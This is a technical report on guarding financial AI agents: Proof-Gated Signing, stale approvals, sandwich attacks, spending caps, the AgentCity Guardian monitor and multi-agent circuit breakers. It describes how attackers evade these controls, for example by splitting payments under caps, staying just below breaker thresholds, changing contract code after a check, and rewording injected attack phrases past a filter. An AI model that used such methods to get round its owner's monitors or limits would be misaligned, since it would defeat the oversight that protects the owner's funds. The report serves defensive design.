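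## Proof-Gated Signing and approvals that go out of date

Even if a verifier replies before its deadline, its verdict may be out of date by the time the action executes. The verifier checks the action against the prices, balances and contract code at one moment, and any of these may change before execution. This change is called state drift. *Mind the Gap* (2025), which looks for this problem in AI agents that use software tools, calls the resulting weakness a "time-of-check to time-of-use" vulnerability.

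### How a correct approval goes wrong

Suppose the company's agent proposes to swap its $50,000 for ether in a pool that holds $7.5 million in dollar tokens and 2,500 ether, which puts the price at $3,000. In a common type of pool, the product of the two amounts stays the same after every trade, so each purchase of ether raises the price. Ignoring fees, the company should get 16.56 ether at an average price of $3,020, which is 0.7% worse than the market price and within the company's 1% limit. Ten verifiers simulate the swap, see 16.56 ether and approve it.

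A trader who has seen the pending swap then buys $450,000 of ether from the same pool, which pushes the price up. The company's swap executes next and gets only 14.74 ether. The trader immediately sells the ether for about $455,500. This is a sandwich attack, and it costs the company about $5,400.

Swap contracts usually let whoever places the order set a minimum amount to receive, and a sensible minimum would have cancelled this swap. But the agent sets that minimum, and a careless or manipulated agent may set it to zero.

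Slashing doesn't help, because every verifier was right when it signed. Even if every verdict is audited, the expected penalty is zero however large the stake. A service could slash verifiers whenever an approved swap turned out badly, but careful verifiers would then pay for events they couldn't foresee. They would have to charge for that risk or reject volatile trades.

*Transaction Simulation Spoofing*, by the security company Scam Sniffer, describes a real theft of this kind, which Vumetric's *New Web3 attack exploits transaction simulations to steal crypto* (January 2025) also covers. A phishing site offered a free "claim", and the victim's wallet simulated the transaction and showed a tiny gain. The thieves then changed the contract behind the claim. About 30 seconds later the victim signed, and lost 143.45 ether, worth about $461,000. Scam Sniffer advises wallets to refresh the simulation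 just before signing. That would have exposed this theft, but thieves can also change a contract after the victim signs.

### Conditions enforced at execution

*Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a guard that closes this gap by having the wallet test a transaction's result as it executes. The guard program holds the signing key, so the agent can't send anything without the guard. It would handle the company's swap as follows.

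1. The guard runs the swap on a copy of the blockchain and records the effects: $50,000 leaves and 16.56 ether arrives. It refuses transactions that break fixed rules, for example by sending money to an unapproved recipient or leaving an untrusted contract with permission to spend.
2. A solver, a program that searches for any values that would break a rule, checks the loss for every price within 0.5% of the quoted one. In Ghosh's tests, a transaction could lose up to 3% of the value sent plus $25. At the worst prices in the range, the company would lose about $830, and the limit is about $1,530.
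3. The guard turns the simulated result into conditions, with a 1% tolerance on what the wallet receives. No more than $50,000 may leave, and at least 16.39 ether must arrive. The solver then proves that any result meeting these conditions also satisfies the policy. The worst such result loses about $1,320.
4. The wallet runs the swap and tests the conditions in a single transaction. If any condition fails, the blockchain undoes everything.

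In the sandwich above, the wallet would have received 14.74 ether, so the swap would have failed. The company would have paid a network fee and kept its dollars.

The guarantee holds however much the state drifts, because no other transaction can run between the swap and the test of its result. Ghosh proves that if the solver completes its proof and the wallet completes the transaction, the actual result satisfies the policy for every price in the range. Ghosh concedes that this policy doesn't need a solver, because checking the extreme prices would be enough. A solver would be more useful for complicated rules, such as limits that link several assets. When the solver refuses a transaction, it also gives an example of prices that would break the policy.

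### Results on 260 scenarios

Ghosh tested the guard on a private blockchain with 140 harmful scenarios and 120 harmless ones. The harmful scenarios included false invoices, fake exchanges and sandwich attacks. Ghosh labeled the scenarios by measuring what attackers gained without the guard, so the policy under test did not affect the labels.

The comparison included a fixed list of approved contracts and recipients, and a version of Proof-Gated Signing that simulated and checked each transaction but set no conditions on its execution.

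| Guard | Harmful scenarios prevented | Harmless scenarios passed | Attackers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | $12.18 million |
| Fixed list | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
| Simulation and policy only | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
| Proof-Gated Signing | 93.6% | 97.5% | $42,000 |

In 50 of the harmful scenarios, an attacker changed the state between the check and the execution. The simulation-only guard missed all 50, and the fixed list missed 40. With the full system, attackers gained nothing in any of them. The wallet cancelled 40 of the transactions. In the other ten, the attacker read the conditions in the pending transaction and looked for a sandwich attack that would satisfy them, but found no profitable one.

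That last result depends on the sizes of the pool and the trade. In general, an attacker who knows the conditions can take up to roughly the tolerance, which is about $500 on the company's swap before fees. A tighter tolerance leaves less to take but cancels more honest swaps.

Ten of the cancelled transactions were payments in a token whose owner could charge a fee on every transfer. The owner set the fee to zero during the check and then raised it to between 30% and 90%. The wallet sent the right amount, so its balance would not have revealed the fee, but the payee would have received as little as a tenth of the payment. The guard stopped these payments because it also sets conditions on what the payee receives. When Ghosh removed those conditions, all ten attacks succeeded.

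Ghosh also used a Claude model to review 60 of the attacks. It prevented 58.3% of them, compared with 93.3% for Proof-Gated Signing on the same set. Giving the model the simulations didn't raise its overall score, and made it worse at one drift attack, in which the attacker replaced a contract's code after the check. The model approved two of five such transactions without the simulation and all five with it, because the simulation showed nothing wrong. Verifiers that use language models could make the same mistake. However, the model flagged all five sandwich cases before anyone attacked, because the agent had set no minimum.

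All nine attacks that got past Proof-Gated Signing were slow drains. The agent made 20 to 30 swaps on an attacker's exchange, each losing about 1.8%, within the 3% allowance. A $5,000 budget per session limited the damage to between $4,530 and $4,760 each time.

Ghosh designed both the guard and the attacks, so the overall percentages may not carry over to real attacks. The results for each type of attack are more useful because they show which condition stops which attacks.

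The conditions added about 41,100 gas to a typical transaction, raising it from 89,900 to 131,000. At a gas price of 10 billionths of an ether and $3,000 per ether, the added gas costs about $1.20. Newton's direct validation uses about 5 to 12 times as much gas as these conditions. The guard's check took a median of 163 milliseconds, and 95% of checks finished within 275 milliseconds.

### What the guarantee leaves out

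The theorem covers only assets whose balances and prices the guard tracks. It doesn't cover collectible tokens or permissions that an agent grants by signing a message outside the blockchain. It also assumes that the policy is sensible, that true prices lie within the range, that tracked tokens report balances accurately, and that the agent has no other way to spend the money.

The guard also refuses some legitimate transactions. A bridge to another blockchain takes money without immediately giving anything back, so the guard refuses real bridges as well as fake ones unless the owner lists the real ones. In five longer sessions, it approved 183 of 200 ordinary transactions, but only 155 when prices in the pools drifted from its fixed price source.

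Ghosh's guard is a single program with no stake behind it, so the company has to trust whoever runs it. A group of staked verifiers could do the same job, each repeating the simulation and the proof before signing the conditions. If they signed conditions that didn't guarantee the policy would be followed, a challenger could prove the mistake and have them slashed. Slashing would discourage false proofs, and the wallet would handle drift.

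### How much changes before execution

Ghosh didn't measure how often real transactions drift and calls that measurement the most valuable next step. Heimbach and Babel (2026) provide part of the answer in *EVM Workloads in the Wild*. They re-ran transactions from September 2025 on older states of Ethereum and Base and compared the values that each transaction wrote to the same storage locations.

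| State used for the re-run | Values unchanged, Ethereum | Values unchanged, Base |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the same block | 78.5% | 67.8% |
| 20 blocks earlier | 59.6% | 43.1% |

Twenty blocks are about four minutes on Ethereum but 40 seconds on Base, so results go out of date faster on Base. Most of these changes are probably harmless, since every trade changes a pool's balances slightly. *Becoming Immutable* (2025) simulated the same transactions in different candidate blocks and found that the risk of failure was concentrated in a small subset of swaps.

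Cancelling an action whenever something has changed would therefore stop many good ones. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, using an ordinary database and tasks such as restarting jobs and changing access rights. While an agent's action was pending, another program changed the data. When the change was harmless, a guard that blocked actions after any change to the system stopped all of them, and a guard that blocked actions if the record had a new version stopped 80%. A guard that rechecked only the safety conditions stopped none.

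All three guards blocked every unsafe change that the conditions covered. But the guard that re-tested the conditions missed all five hazards that the conditions left out. Its database write took a median of 0.19 milliseconds, so a last-moment test adds almost no delay to this kind of action.

Many agents act where no such test is possible. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies agents that use web browsers. The page can change while the model decides where to click, and a browser can't combine the check and the click into one step. Checking again just before the click leaves less time for the page to change, but it can still change before the click.

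### What delay costs

A swap that waits for verifiers is exposed to changes in price. Random moves partly cancel out, so the typical move grows with the square root of the delay:

typical move = annual volatility × √(delay / one year).

With 60% annual volatility, an illustrative figure for ether, the company's $50,000 swap faces these risks.

| Delay | Example | Typical move | On $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
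| 1 second | A fast quorum | 0.011% | $5 |
| 4 seconds | Newton's two-round check | 0.021% | $11 |
| 12 seconds | One Ethereum block | 0.037% | $19 |
| 5 minutes | Life of an approval in Newton's sample code | 0.19% | $93 |
| 20 minutes | Waiting out Newton's default challenge window | 0.37% | $185 |

"Typical" means one standard deviation, so about a third of moves are larger. The price is about as likely to move in the company's favour as against it, so for an ordinary swap the delay adds risk but little average loss. An agent that trades on a brief price difference loses more, because faster competitors will take the profit first. A long-lived approval is also dangerous if an attacker controls the agent, because the attacker can wait for the price to move against the company before using the approval.

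The square-root rule assumes steady volatility and many small, independent moves. If volatility rises to 300% in a crash, every figure in the table is five times larger. The rule fails for sudden jumps. It gives a typical move of 0.34% over 17 minutes, but the USR token lost 97.5% of its value in that time.

A shorter delay makes a price jump less likely to hit a pending swap, but doesn't make the jump smaller. If ether fell 10% once a month at a random moment, the fall would hit about one swap in 216,000 with a 12-second delay, and one in 2,160 with a 20-minute delay. With either delay, a company selling $50,000 of ether in an affected swap would lose $5,000.

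An approval's lifetime could instead depend on conditions. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, calculate it by dividing the distance from the safety limit by the recent average rate of movement. If a price is 0.3% inside its limit and moves 0.011% a second, the approval lasts about 27 seconds. This is cautious when moves partly cancel out, but an abrupt change can still push the price past the limit before the approval expires.

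Shraga and colleagues tested the method on five simulated systems, including a sensor network and a job dispatcher. After eight simulation steps, between 3.4% and 24.7% of correct approvals had become wrong. The method cut this to between 0% and 1.8%. Part of the improvement could come from rejecting more actions. They measured how this affected performance in only one system, where the average didn't fall.

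### Where the time goes

A verifier first has to fetch data. Ghosh's solver took only milliseconds, and requests to the blockchain node for the simulation took up most of the 163 milliseconds. That node ran locally, so a remote one would take longer.

If the verifier uses a language model, the model usually takes much longer than everything else. *ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) reports times for a simple check and a model-based one in a system of cooperating AI agents. The simple check compares each sentence with 20 known attack phrases and takes about 5 milliseconds. In the tests with GPT-5 as the agent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the verifier, each call to the verifier took 2,450 milliseconds on average, about 490 times as long. The system made five such calls for each output it checked.

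The fast gate is also easier to fool. Reworded attacks still succeeded 57% to 67% of the time with the gates on. A classifier based on a language model stopped all of them on two of the three agent models tested, and cut their success to 43% on the third. A service could run the fast gate on everything and save the slow check for actions that could do serious harm.

Messages then have to travel between the verifiers and the gateway. *Shutterized Optimism* reports measurements from a working network whose nodes jointly produce decryption keys, a process that also needs replies from a set share of nodes. Each cryptographic step took less than 10 milliseconds, but most keys arrived just over a second after the request, and nearly all within three seconds. Network latency and the way nodes passed messages on caused most of the delay.

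The gateway also has to wait for enough replies. Suppose ten verifiers take one second on average, with exponentially distributed times (many quick replies and a few slow ones). The average wait for the seventh reply is

1/10 + 1/9 + 1/8 + 1/7 + 1/6 + 1/5 + 1/4 ≈ 1.1 seconds.

Waiting for all ten would take 2.9 seconds, because it includes the slowest few. The wait depends more on the share of verifiers required than on their number, so waiting for 67 of 100 also takes about 1.1 seconds. These estimates hold only if the verifiers aren't all slow at once, as they might be on an unusual transaction.

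### A chain of 200 actions

A delay that hardly matters for one swap can make a longer task impractical. An agent that rebalances a portfolio or manages many small loans might take 200 actions in a row, each depending on the result of the one before.

| Check before each action | Time per action | Total for 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-matching gate | 5 ms | 1 second |
| Proof-Gated Signing | 163 ms | 33 seconds |
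| One language-model call | 2.45 s | 8 minutes |
| Newton's two-round check | 4 s | 13 minutes |
| Five language-model calls, one after another | 12.25 s | 41 minutes |

If each action also has to wait for its own Ethereum block, the full sequence takes at least 40 minutes, even if each check is instant. At 60% annualized volatility, ether typically moves about 0.5% in that time, so the original plan may be out of date by the last action.

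A longer chain of actions is also more likely to include a timeout. In the earlier example with five verifiers, about one request in 1,000 timed out by chance. At that rate, a chain of 200 actions has an 18% chance of at least one timeout.

Only checks that must wait for one another add up this way. Verifiers can check independent actions at the same time, and some actions can share one check. Proof-Gated Signing accepts a batch of calls, which the wallet executes together under one set of conditions. Batching works only if the agent can plan the whole batch in advance.

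### Trading ahead of the check

A verifier has to see a swap to check it, so it has time to trade on that information first. Any of Newton's operators, for example, could buy ether through an unrelated account, sign a correct approval, and sell after the company's purchase has raised the price. Because the approval would be correct, Newton's rules would give no reason to slash the operator. Adding verifiers makes a false approval harder but also gives more people advance notice of the trade.

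Experience with private trading services suggests this risk is real. In *No Place to Hide*, Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026) looked for sandwich attacks on trades that users had tried to protect, mostly by not announcing them publicly. From July 2023 to June 2026, they found 28.0 million attacks on Solana and 30,607 on Ethereum. The Solana attackers kept about $345 million after fees, and the Ethereum attackers about $255,000.

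On Ethereum, some leaks came from auctions that show pending trades to approved or anonymous traders, who are supposed to trade only after the user. On Solana, the evidence first pointed to certain validators and later to particular trading applications. The researchers found no such attacks on Arbitrum, whose design resembles Base's, so access to a pending trade doesn't always lead to abuse. Their count covers only persistent attackers, so it would miss a verifier that attacked only occasionally.

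Private submission keeps a swap off the public network and sends it directly to the companies that assemble blocks. Vinyas and Janicot (2025), in *Private MEV Protection RPCs*, sent 273 transactions through each of four such services. Successful transactions took an average of 1.34 to 1.86 blocks to appear, about 4 to 10 seconds longer than if they had made the next block. Both researchers work for CoW DAO, which is linked to MEV Blocker, the fastest of the four services.

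Encryption can hide a swap from the block's assembler as well. The validators first fix the order of the encrypted transactions, and then a group of key holders releases the keys. *SoK*, the survey of Tendermint blockchains, reports that extracting a key with 100 key holders took 147 milliseconds on one processor core, excluding network delays.

On Ethereum, the wait would be much longer. In *EIP-8184*, Elowsson, Florentine and Ma (2026) propose LUCID, an encrypted system in which a transaction executes one block after it is included. *Same-Slot Decryption for LUCID* puts the extra delay at about 12 seconds and suggests a way for some transactions to avoid it, with slashing for block builders that break a promise to include them. For the company's swap, a typical price move over 12 seconds is $19, which is small compared with the $5,400 the company lost in the sandwich attack. But an agent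 rushing to add collateral to a loan might prefer to send its transaction publicly and risk an attack rather than wait.

Encryption can also slow useful reactions. *Reveal, Correct, Then Pay* (2026) points out that traders can't correct a manipulated price until somebody decrypts the transaction that moved it.

LUCID is still a draft, and *A Criticism of LUCID and Encryption-Scheme-Agnostic Encrypted Mempool Designs* argues that encryption good enough for such a system may not exist yet. LUCID also depends on another proposed change, which would make it harder for block builders to leave out valid transactions. The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026) reported that developers were debating whether to drop that change from the upgrade after next.

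Neither method hides the swap from the verifiers, who have to read it to check it. To limit what they gain, a service can show each swap to fewer verifiers and shorten the time between the check and the execution. Conditions like Ghosh's also help, because they limit how far anyone can move the price before the wallet cancels the swap.

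## Spending caps and automatic halts for fast-moving agents

When an agent acts too fast for anyone to check every action, its owner can limit how much it could lose before somebody stops it. The owner can cap its spending, run a program that halts it when its behaviour looks wrong, or do both. The possible loss is

spending rate × time until the agent stops.

An agent that moves $5,000 a minute exposes $100,000 in 20 minutes, the length of Newton's default challenge window. This is an upper limit on the loss, since the agent may get something of value for the money. The time used in this calculation has to include both noticing the problem and stopping the agent. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article on halting AI systems, includes the case of an agent that liquidates a portfolio before its owner can react.

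### Matching the cap to the stake

Suppose seven verifiers have each staked $100,000 and approve the agent's payments under Newton's default penalty of 10%. A successful challenge costs them $70,000 in total, and the agent spends more than that after 14 minutes. If the wallet's contract allows no more than $70,000 in any 20-minute period, the amount still open to challenge never exceeds the slash. If challengers catch only half of the false approvals, the cap has to fall to $35,000. In the terms of the one-round condition,

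spending during the challenge window ≤ c × α × S,

where S is the stake of the verifiers who signed. If the same verifiers approve payments for ten companies, all ten have to share this limit.

The cap works only if somebody finds the fault in time. If nobody notices for a day, a cap of $70,000 per 20 minutes lets about $5 million through, and it is too late to slash the signers for most of it. The owner therefore also needs a daily cap.

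The contract also has to total spending over a rolling period. If the total resets every 20 minutes, the agent can spend $70,000 just before a reset and another $70,000 just after it. Payments that arrive together can also exceed a cap. *Provable Authority* (2026), which proposes rules for what an agent may do alone, includes a case in which two $4,000 payments arrive at once when only $5,000 of the monthly allowance is left. If the software checks both payments against the allowance before deducting either, the agent spends $8,000.

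Caps can also block useful spending. In an experiment reported in *APEX* (2026), limits on what agents could pay for online services cut total spending by 27.3%, or $150, but only 52.8% of requests succeeded. The limits blocked requests for exceeding the budget, harmful or not, so the saving doesn't measure how much loss the limits prevented.

### Ten agents with separate caps

If the company runs ten agents and gives each a cap of $70,000, together they can spend $700,000 in 20 minutes, but a successful challenge still costs the verifiers only $70,000. The agents probably run the same model, so a web page that tricks one may trick the others too.

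An attacker may also create more agents, since each gets its own cap. AgentCity, the proposed economy of AI agents governed by smart contracts, makes each agent lock up 1,000 units of stake to register, so Ruan and Zhang calculate that 50 fake agents would need 50,000. That is only about $120 at the prototype's prices, and agents get their stake back when they leave. Production stakes would be much larger.

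The solution is to make the agents share one allowance. In *Concordat* (2026), a software framework for AI agents, an agent that hands work to another gives up part of its own budget. An agent with $70,000 could give ten helpers $7,000 each, but would then have nothing left for its own spending. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could have increased its own budget by $10,000 by giving a helper minus $10,000. The next version fixed this.

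*Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets, uses the programming language Rust to prevent double spending. Rust's compiler rejects any program that tries to spend a budget after dividing it. However, code with access to the function that creates budgets can still create a new one. This approach works only inside one developer's software, so if the agents belong to different people, the contract that holds the money has to track their spending.

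### AllPath's record

AllPath is a stock-trading agent that has made simulated trades at live market prices since August 2026. It has no staked verifiers. Code, the agent itself and a human operator share the checking (Zhang, 2026, *AllPath*).

The code limits the value of each order and the number of trades a day, with extra limits for options. It exempts sales of option positions from the value limits, because blocking a sale could trap the owner in a losing investment. The daily trade limit still applies to these sales, so it could also trap the owner.

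Each night the agent reviews its trades, using at most 12 rounds of tool calls and no tools that can place orders. It may propose new trading rules, but it can't switch a strategy on or off, or change who has to approve its trades. The operator, who is also the paper's first author, approves decisions that need judgement.

Zhang first reviewed every rule change from the nightly review, then let changes take effect automatically if they passed the code's checks.

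| | Human approval | Automatic approval |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 11–27 August | 27 August–2 October |
| Changes proposed | 6 | 56 |
| Changes applied | 4 | 56 |
| Rejected by the code | 0 | 0 |
| Time to a decision | 8.8 hours (median) | About 2 minutes or less |

Zhang rejected two changes that would have made the agent buy closer to the market price after a rally, because Zhang expected semiconductor shares to fall back. Both changes had passed the code's checks, since code can check whether a rule is well formed but not whether it is wise.

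An 8.8-hour wait for human review is acceptable for rules that guide slow trades, but an agent that kept spending $5,000 a minute during that wait would put $2.64 million at risk. Reviews after the fact took longer. During the automatic period the agent added 19 rules, and Zhang removed 11 of them after a median of eight days. Some may have been harmless, but spending caps would have had to limit the damage from any bad ones until they were removed.

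One of the caps had failed. A strategy stored its target of 20% of the portfolio as 0.2, but a rule allowed more purchases while the share was below 12, meaning 12%. A share written as a decimal could never reach 12, so the limit had no effect. The agent's nightly review found the mistake, and Zhang approved the correction.

Zhang found other failures by hand. Four strategies stayed in draft for days, which left their stop-losses (orders to sell if the price falls too far) inactive while every screen looked normal. In another case, AllPath recorded orders as submitted even though the broker's reply contained no order number, and it used up five one-time rules on trades that never happened.

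AllPath also has an automatic breaker. If the account falls too far from its peak, rule changes need human approval again, but the agent keeps trading under its existing rules. The breaker never tripped, so its usefulness is unknown. The record covers only seven and a half weeks and one operator, and Zhang notes that people may judge differently when real money is at stake.

### One task through AgentCity

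AgentCity adds stakes and a monitor that can stop an agent mid-task. When a task always has the same correct output, AgentCity checks the result by comparing hashes. For more valuable work, several agents do the same task and compare results. A human settles disputed results.

Ruan and Zhang give an example job that fetches web pages, sorts them by topic and writes a report. Three executors do the sorting, each backed by 300 units of stake, and two have to agree.

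1. Once the pages have passed their own check, the contract confirms that the sorting service is running its registered code.
2. While an executor works, a monitor called the Guardian compares its output with that of its last 20 tasks. At the third of eight steps, the output is 1.4 standard deviations from normal, below the limit of 2. By the sixth step the executor has called 12 tools, and the limit is 40.
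3. The executors submit their results. Every pair is at least 88% similar, above the required 85%, so the contract accepts the result.
4. The report-writing task can now begin. Its output will need human approval.

If the deviation had reached 2.8 at the sixth step, the Guardian would have frozen the task. Without waiting for the blockchain, a local program would stop the executor and save its memory for inspection. A human would then choose whether to resume the task, amend it, reassign it to another agent or end the whole job. Reassigning the task would cost the executor's owner 100 units, and ending the job would cost the full stake.

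Ruan and Zhang don't mention that one agent supplies two of the three executors in the example, so that agent can get a false result accepted on its own. Separate owners would help less than the paper's calculations suggest. Suppose one executor is dishonest and each of the other two has a 50% chance of noticing a subtle error. Ruan and Zhang put the chance of detection at 75%, the chance that at least one notices. But if only one notices, the other two still form a majority, so the vote blocks the result only if both notice, a 25% chance.

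Most of AgentCity is still only a specification. When Ruan and Zhang published the design, they had run small pilots with five agents and simulated contracts but had not finished their main experiments. They had not measured how often the Guardian catches real misconduct or freezes honest work.

### The cost of a low threshold

Ruan and Zhang expect a false-freeze rate of about 2.28%, because that is the share of a normal distribution more than two standard deviations above the mean. If that rate applied separately to each step, an honest eight-step task would have a 17% chance of being frozen. A higher threshold causes fewer false freezes but lets more attacks through. The figures in the table are for independent steps and an attacker whose output averages 2.5 standard deviations from the honest average, with the same spread as honest output.

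| Threshold | False freezes per step | Chance of a false freeze in 200 steps | Attack steps caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.7% | Over 99.9% | 84% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 99% | 69% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 24% | 31% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.6% | 7% |

If one step in 10,000 is an attack, a threshold of 2 produces about 330 false freezes for every attack it catches. People who review that many false alarms may start clearing them without looking. The Guardian requires two scoring models to agree, which should help, but both read the same text and may make the same mistakes. An agent that changes slowly could also go undetected, because its recent behaviour becomes the baseline.

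Repeated freezes trigger an emergency stop of the whole job. One part of the paper sets the limit at three freezes in 20 minutes, and another sets it at more than three. If a job takes 100 steps in 20 minutes, honest agents would reach three freezes about 40% of the time. An attacker could also stop the job by feeding the agents unusual inputs.

To make this attack harder, Ruan and Zhang would allow agents with good reputations up to six freezes and let people discount false alarms. They would also double the counting period after each emergency stop to prevent repeated attacks. But the longer period would make repeated attacks easier, because an attacker could spread the same number of freezes over 40 minutes instead of 20.

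### Circuit breakers for groups of agents

A monitor that watches one agent at a time can miss a group of agents that each behave normally but together empty a wallet or cause a crash. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes circuit breakers for markets of AI agents, modelled on the rules that pause stock exchanges when prices move sharply.

The proposed circuit breakers would respond to signs such as a jump in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new tools unusually fast. The mildest response would raise fees or limit the activity of particular agents or one part of the market. The strongest would pause everything non-essential. Normal activity would resume once the cause was known and, if necessary, contained.

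Graduated responses make false alarms less disruptive. Suppose an agent moves $5,000 a minute, a breaker reacts after one minute, and an investigation takes another 20 minutes. A full pause limits the exposure to $5,000. Slowing the agent by 90% limits it to $15,000, and if the alarm was false, the agent has kept working, though slowly. A market could therefore set a low threshold for slowing agents and a higher one for stopping them.

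Tomašev and colleagues give no numbers for these thresholds and report no tests. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes giving agents more economic freedom as they pass tougher tests, has the same problem with its own thresholds. Low thresholds are unsafe and high ones restrict useful activity, so someone has to set them by experiment.

Agents can also learn to stay just below a fixed threshold. If a breaker trips at $6,000 a minute, an attacker who moves $5,900 a minute never triggers it and takes $118,000 in 20 minutes. Tomašev and colleagues suggest keeping the thresholds secret and changing them. An attacker might still discover them by trial and error, so a rate limit also needs a cap on the total amount moved.

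A halt also has to reach every agent the task has been delegated to, which is hardest when the agents have different owners. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, points out that no central authority governs agents on the open internet. The company can't pause other people's agents, but its own wallet can block payments to them.

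A halt may leave a job half done. If the company's agent sells ether to repay a loan and is halted before making the repayment, the company could lose its collateral. Tomašev and colleagues want a safe way to resume work after an unnecessary halt, but resuming won't help if the lender has already seized the collateral.

They would also require agents to post a stake before high-consequence tasks. If an independent AI overseer decided that an agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the stake would go to an insurance pool or the victim. Negligence is a matter of judgement, so this penalty would be only as reliable as the overseer.

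### Sorting actions by size and reversibility

Checking only the actions that could do serious harm also saves time. In the example from *Provable Authority*, software approves a $3,800 invoice from an established supplier, while a $50,000 payment to a new supplier goes to a human. In the earlier chain of 200 actions, four-second checks added 13 minutes. If only ten of those actions are large or hard to undo, checking just those ten adds 40 seconds.

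| | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Act now and review later | Act now, within a shared cap |
| Large | Act now if a bond covers the cost of repair | Wait for a blocking check |

Whether an action is reversible depends on what can happen before anybody reverses it. A payment is reversible while a contract holds the money for 20 minutes, but not after the recipient has it. A change to the agent's permissions costs nothing and takes seconds to undo, but an agent that raises its own cap could empty the wallet before anyone undoes the change. The company should treat such a change as a large, irreversible action. AllPath doesn't let the agent change its own authority at all.

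An attacker can try to avoid the check by splitting a large payment. *SoK*, a survey of blockchain payments between agents (the third survey by that name in this report), warns that individually valid payments can together exceed the intended limit. If payments up to $5,000 need no check, an attacker who has tricked the company's agents can take $50,000 in ten payments. An extra limit helps only if it applies to the total of all these payments.

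| Additional limit | How the attacker splits the $50,000 | Loss on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ten payments | $50,000 |
| $10,000 a day per recipient | Ten recipients | $50,000 |
| $10,000 a day per agent | Ten agents | $50,000 |
| $10,000 a day for the whole wallet | Any of these | $10,000 |

Once the wallet reaches its limit, further payments should go to a blocking check. The verifiers need to see the earlier payments, because a single $5,000 invoice may look harmless on its own. The cap also lets an attacker delay the company's ordinary payments by using up the allowance.

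The attacker can return the next day for another $10,000. If the company takes eight days to notice, the time Zhang typically took to remove a rule, it loses $80,000. The session budget in Ghosh's guard has the same limitation if an attacker can keep starting new sessions.

Splitting a payment is riskier for an attacker who has bribed the verifiers, if the verifiers must sign the small payments too. Under Newton's rules, ten false approvals could bring ten successful challenges, each taking 10% of the signers' remaining stake. Seven verifiers with $100,000 each would together lose about $456,000, compared with $70,000 for a single false approval of the whole amount. If small payments need no signature, no verifier can be slashed for them, and the cap is the only protection.
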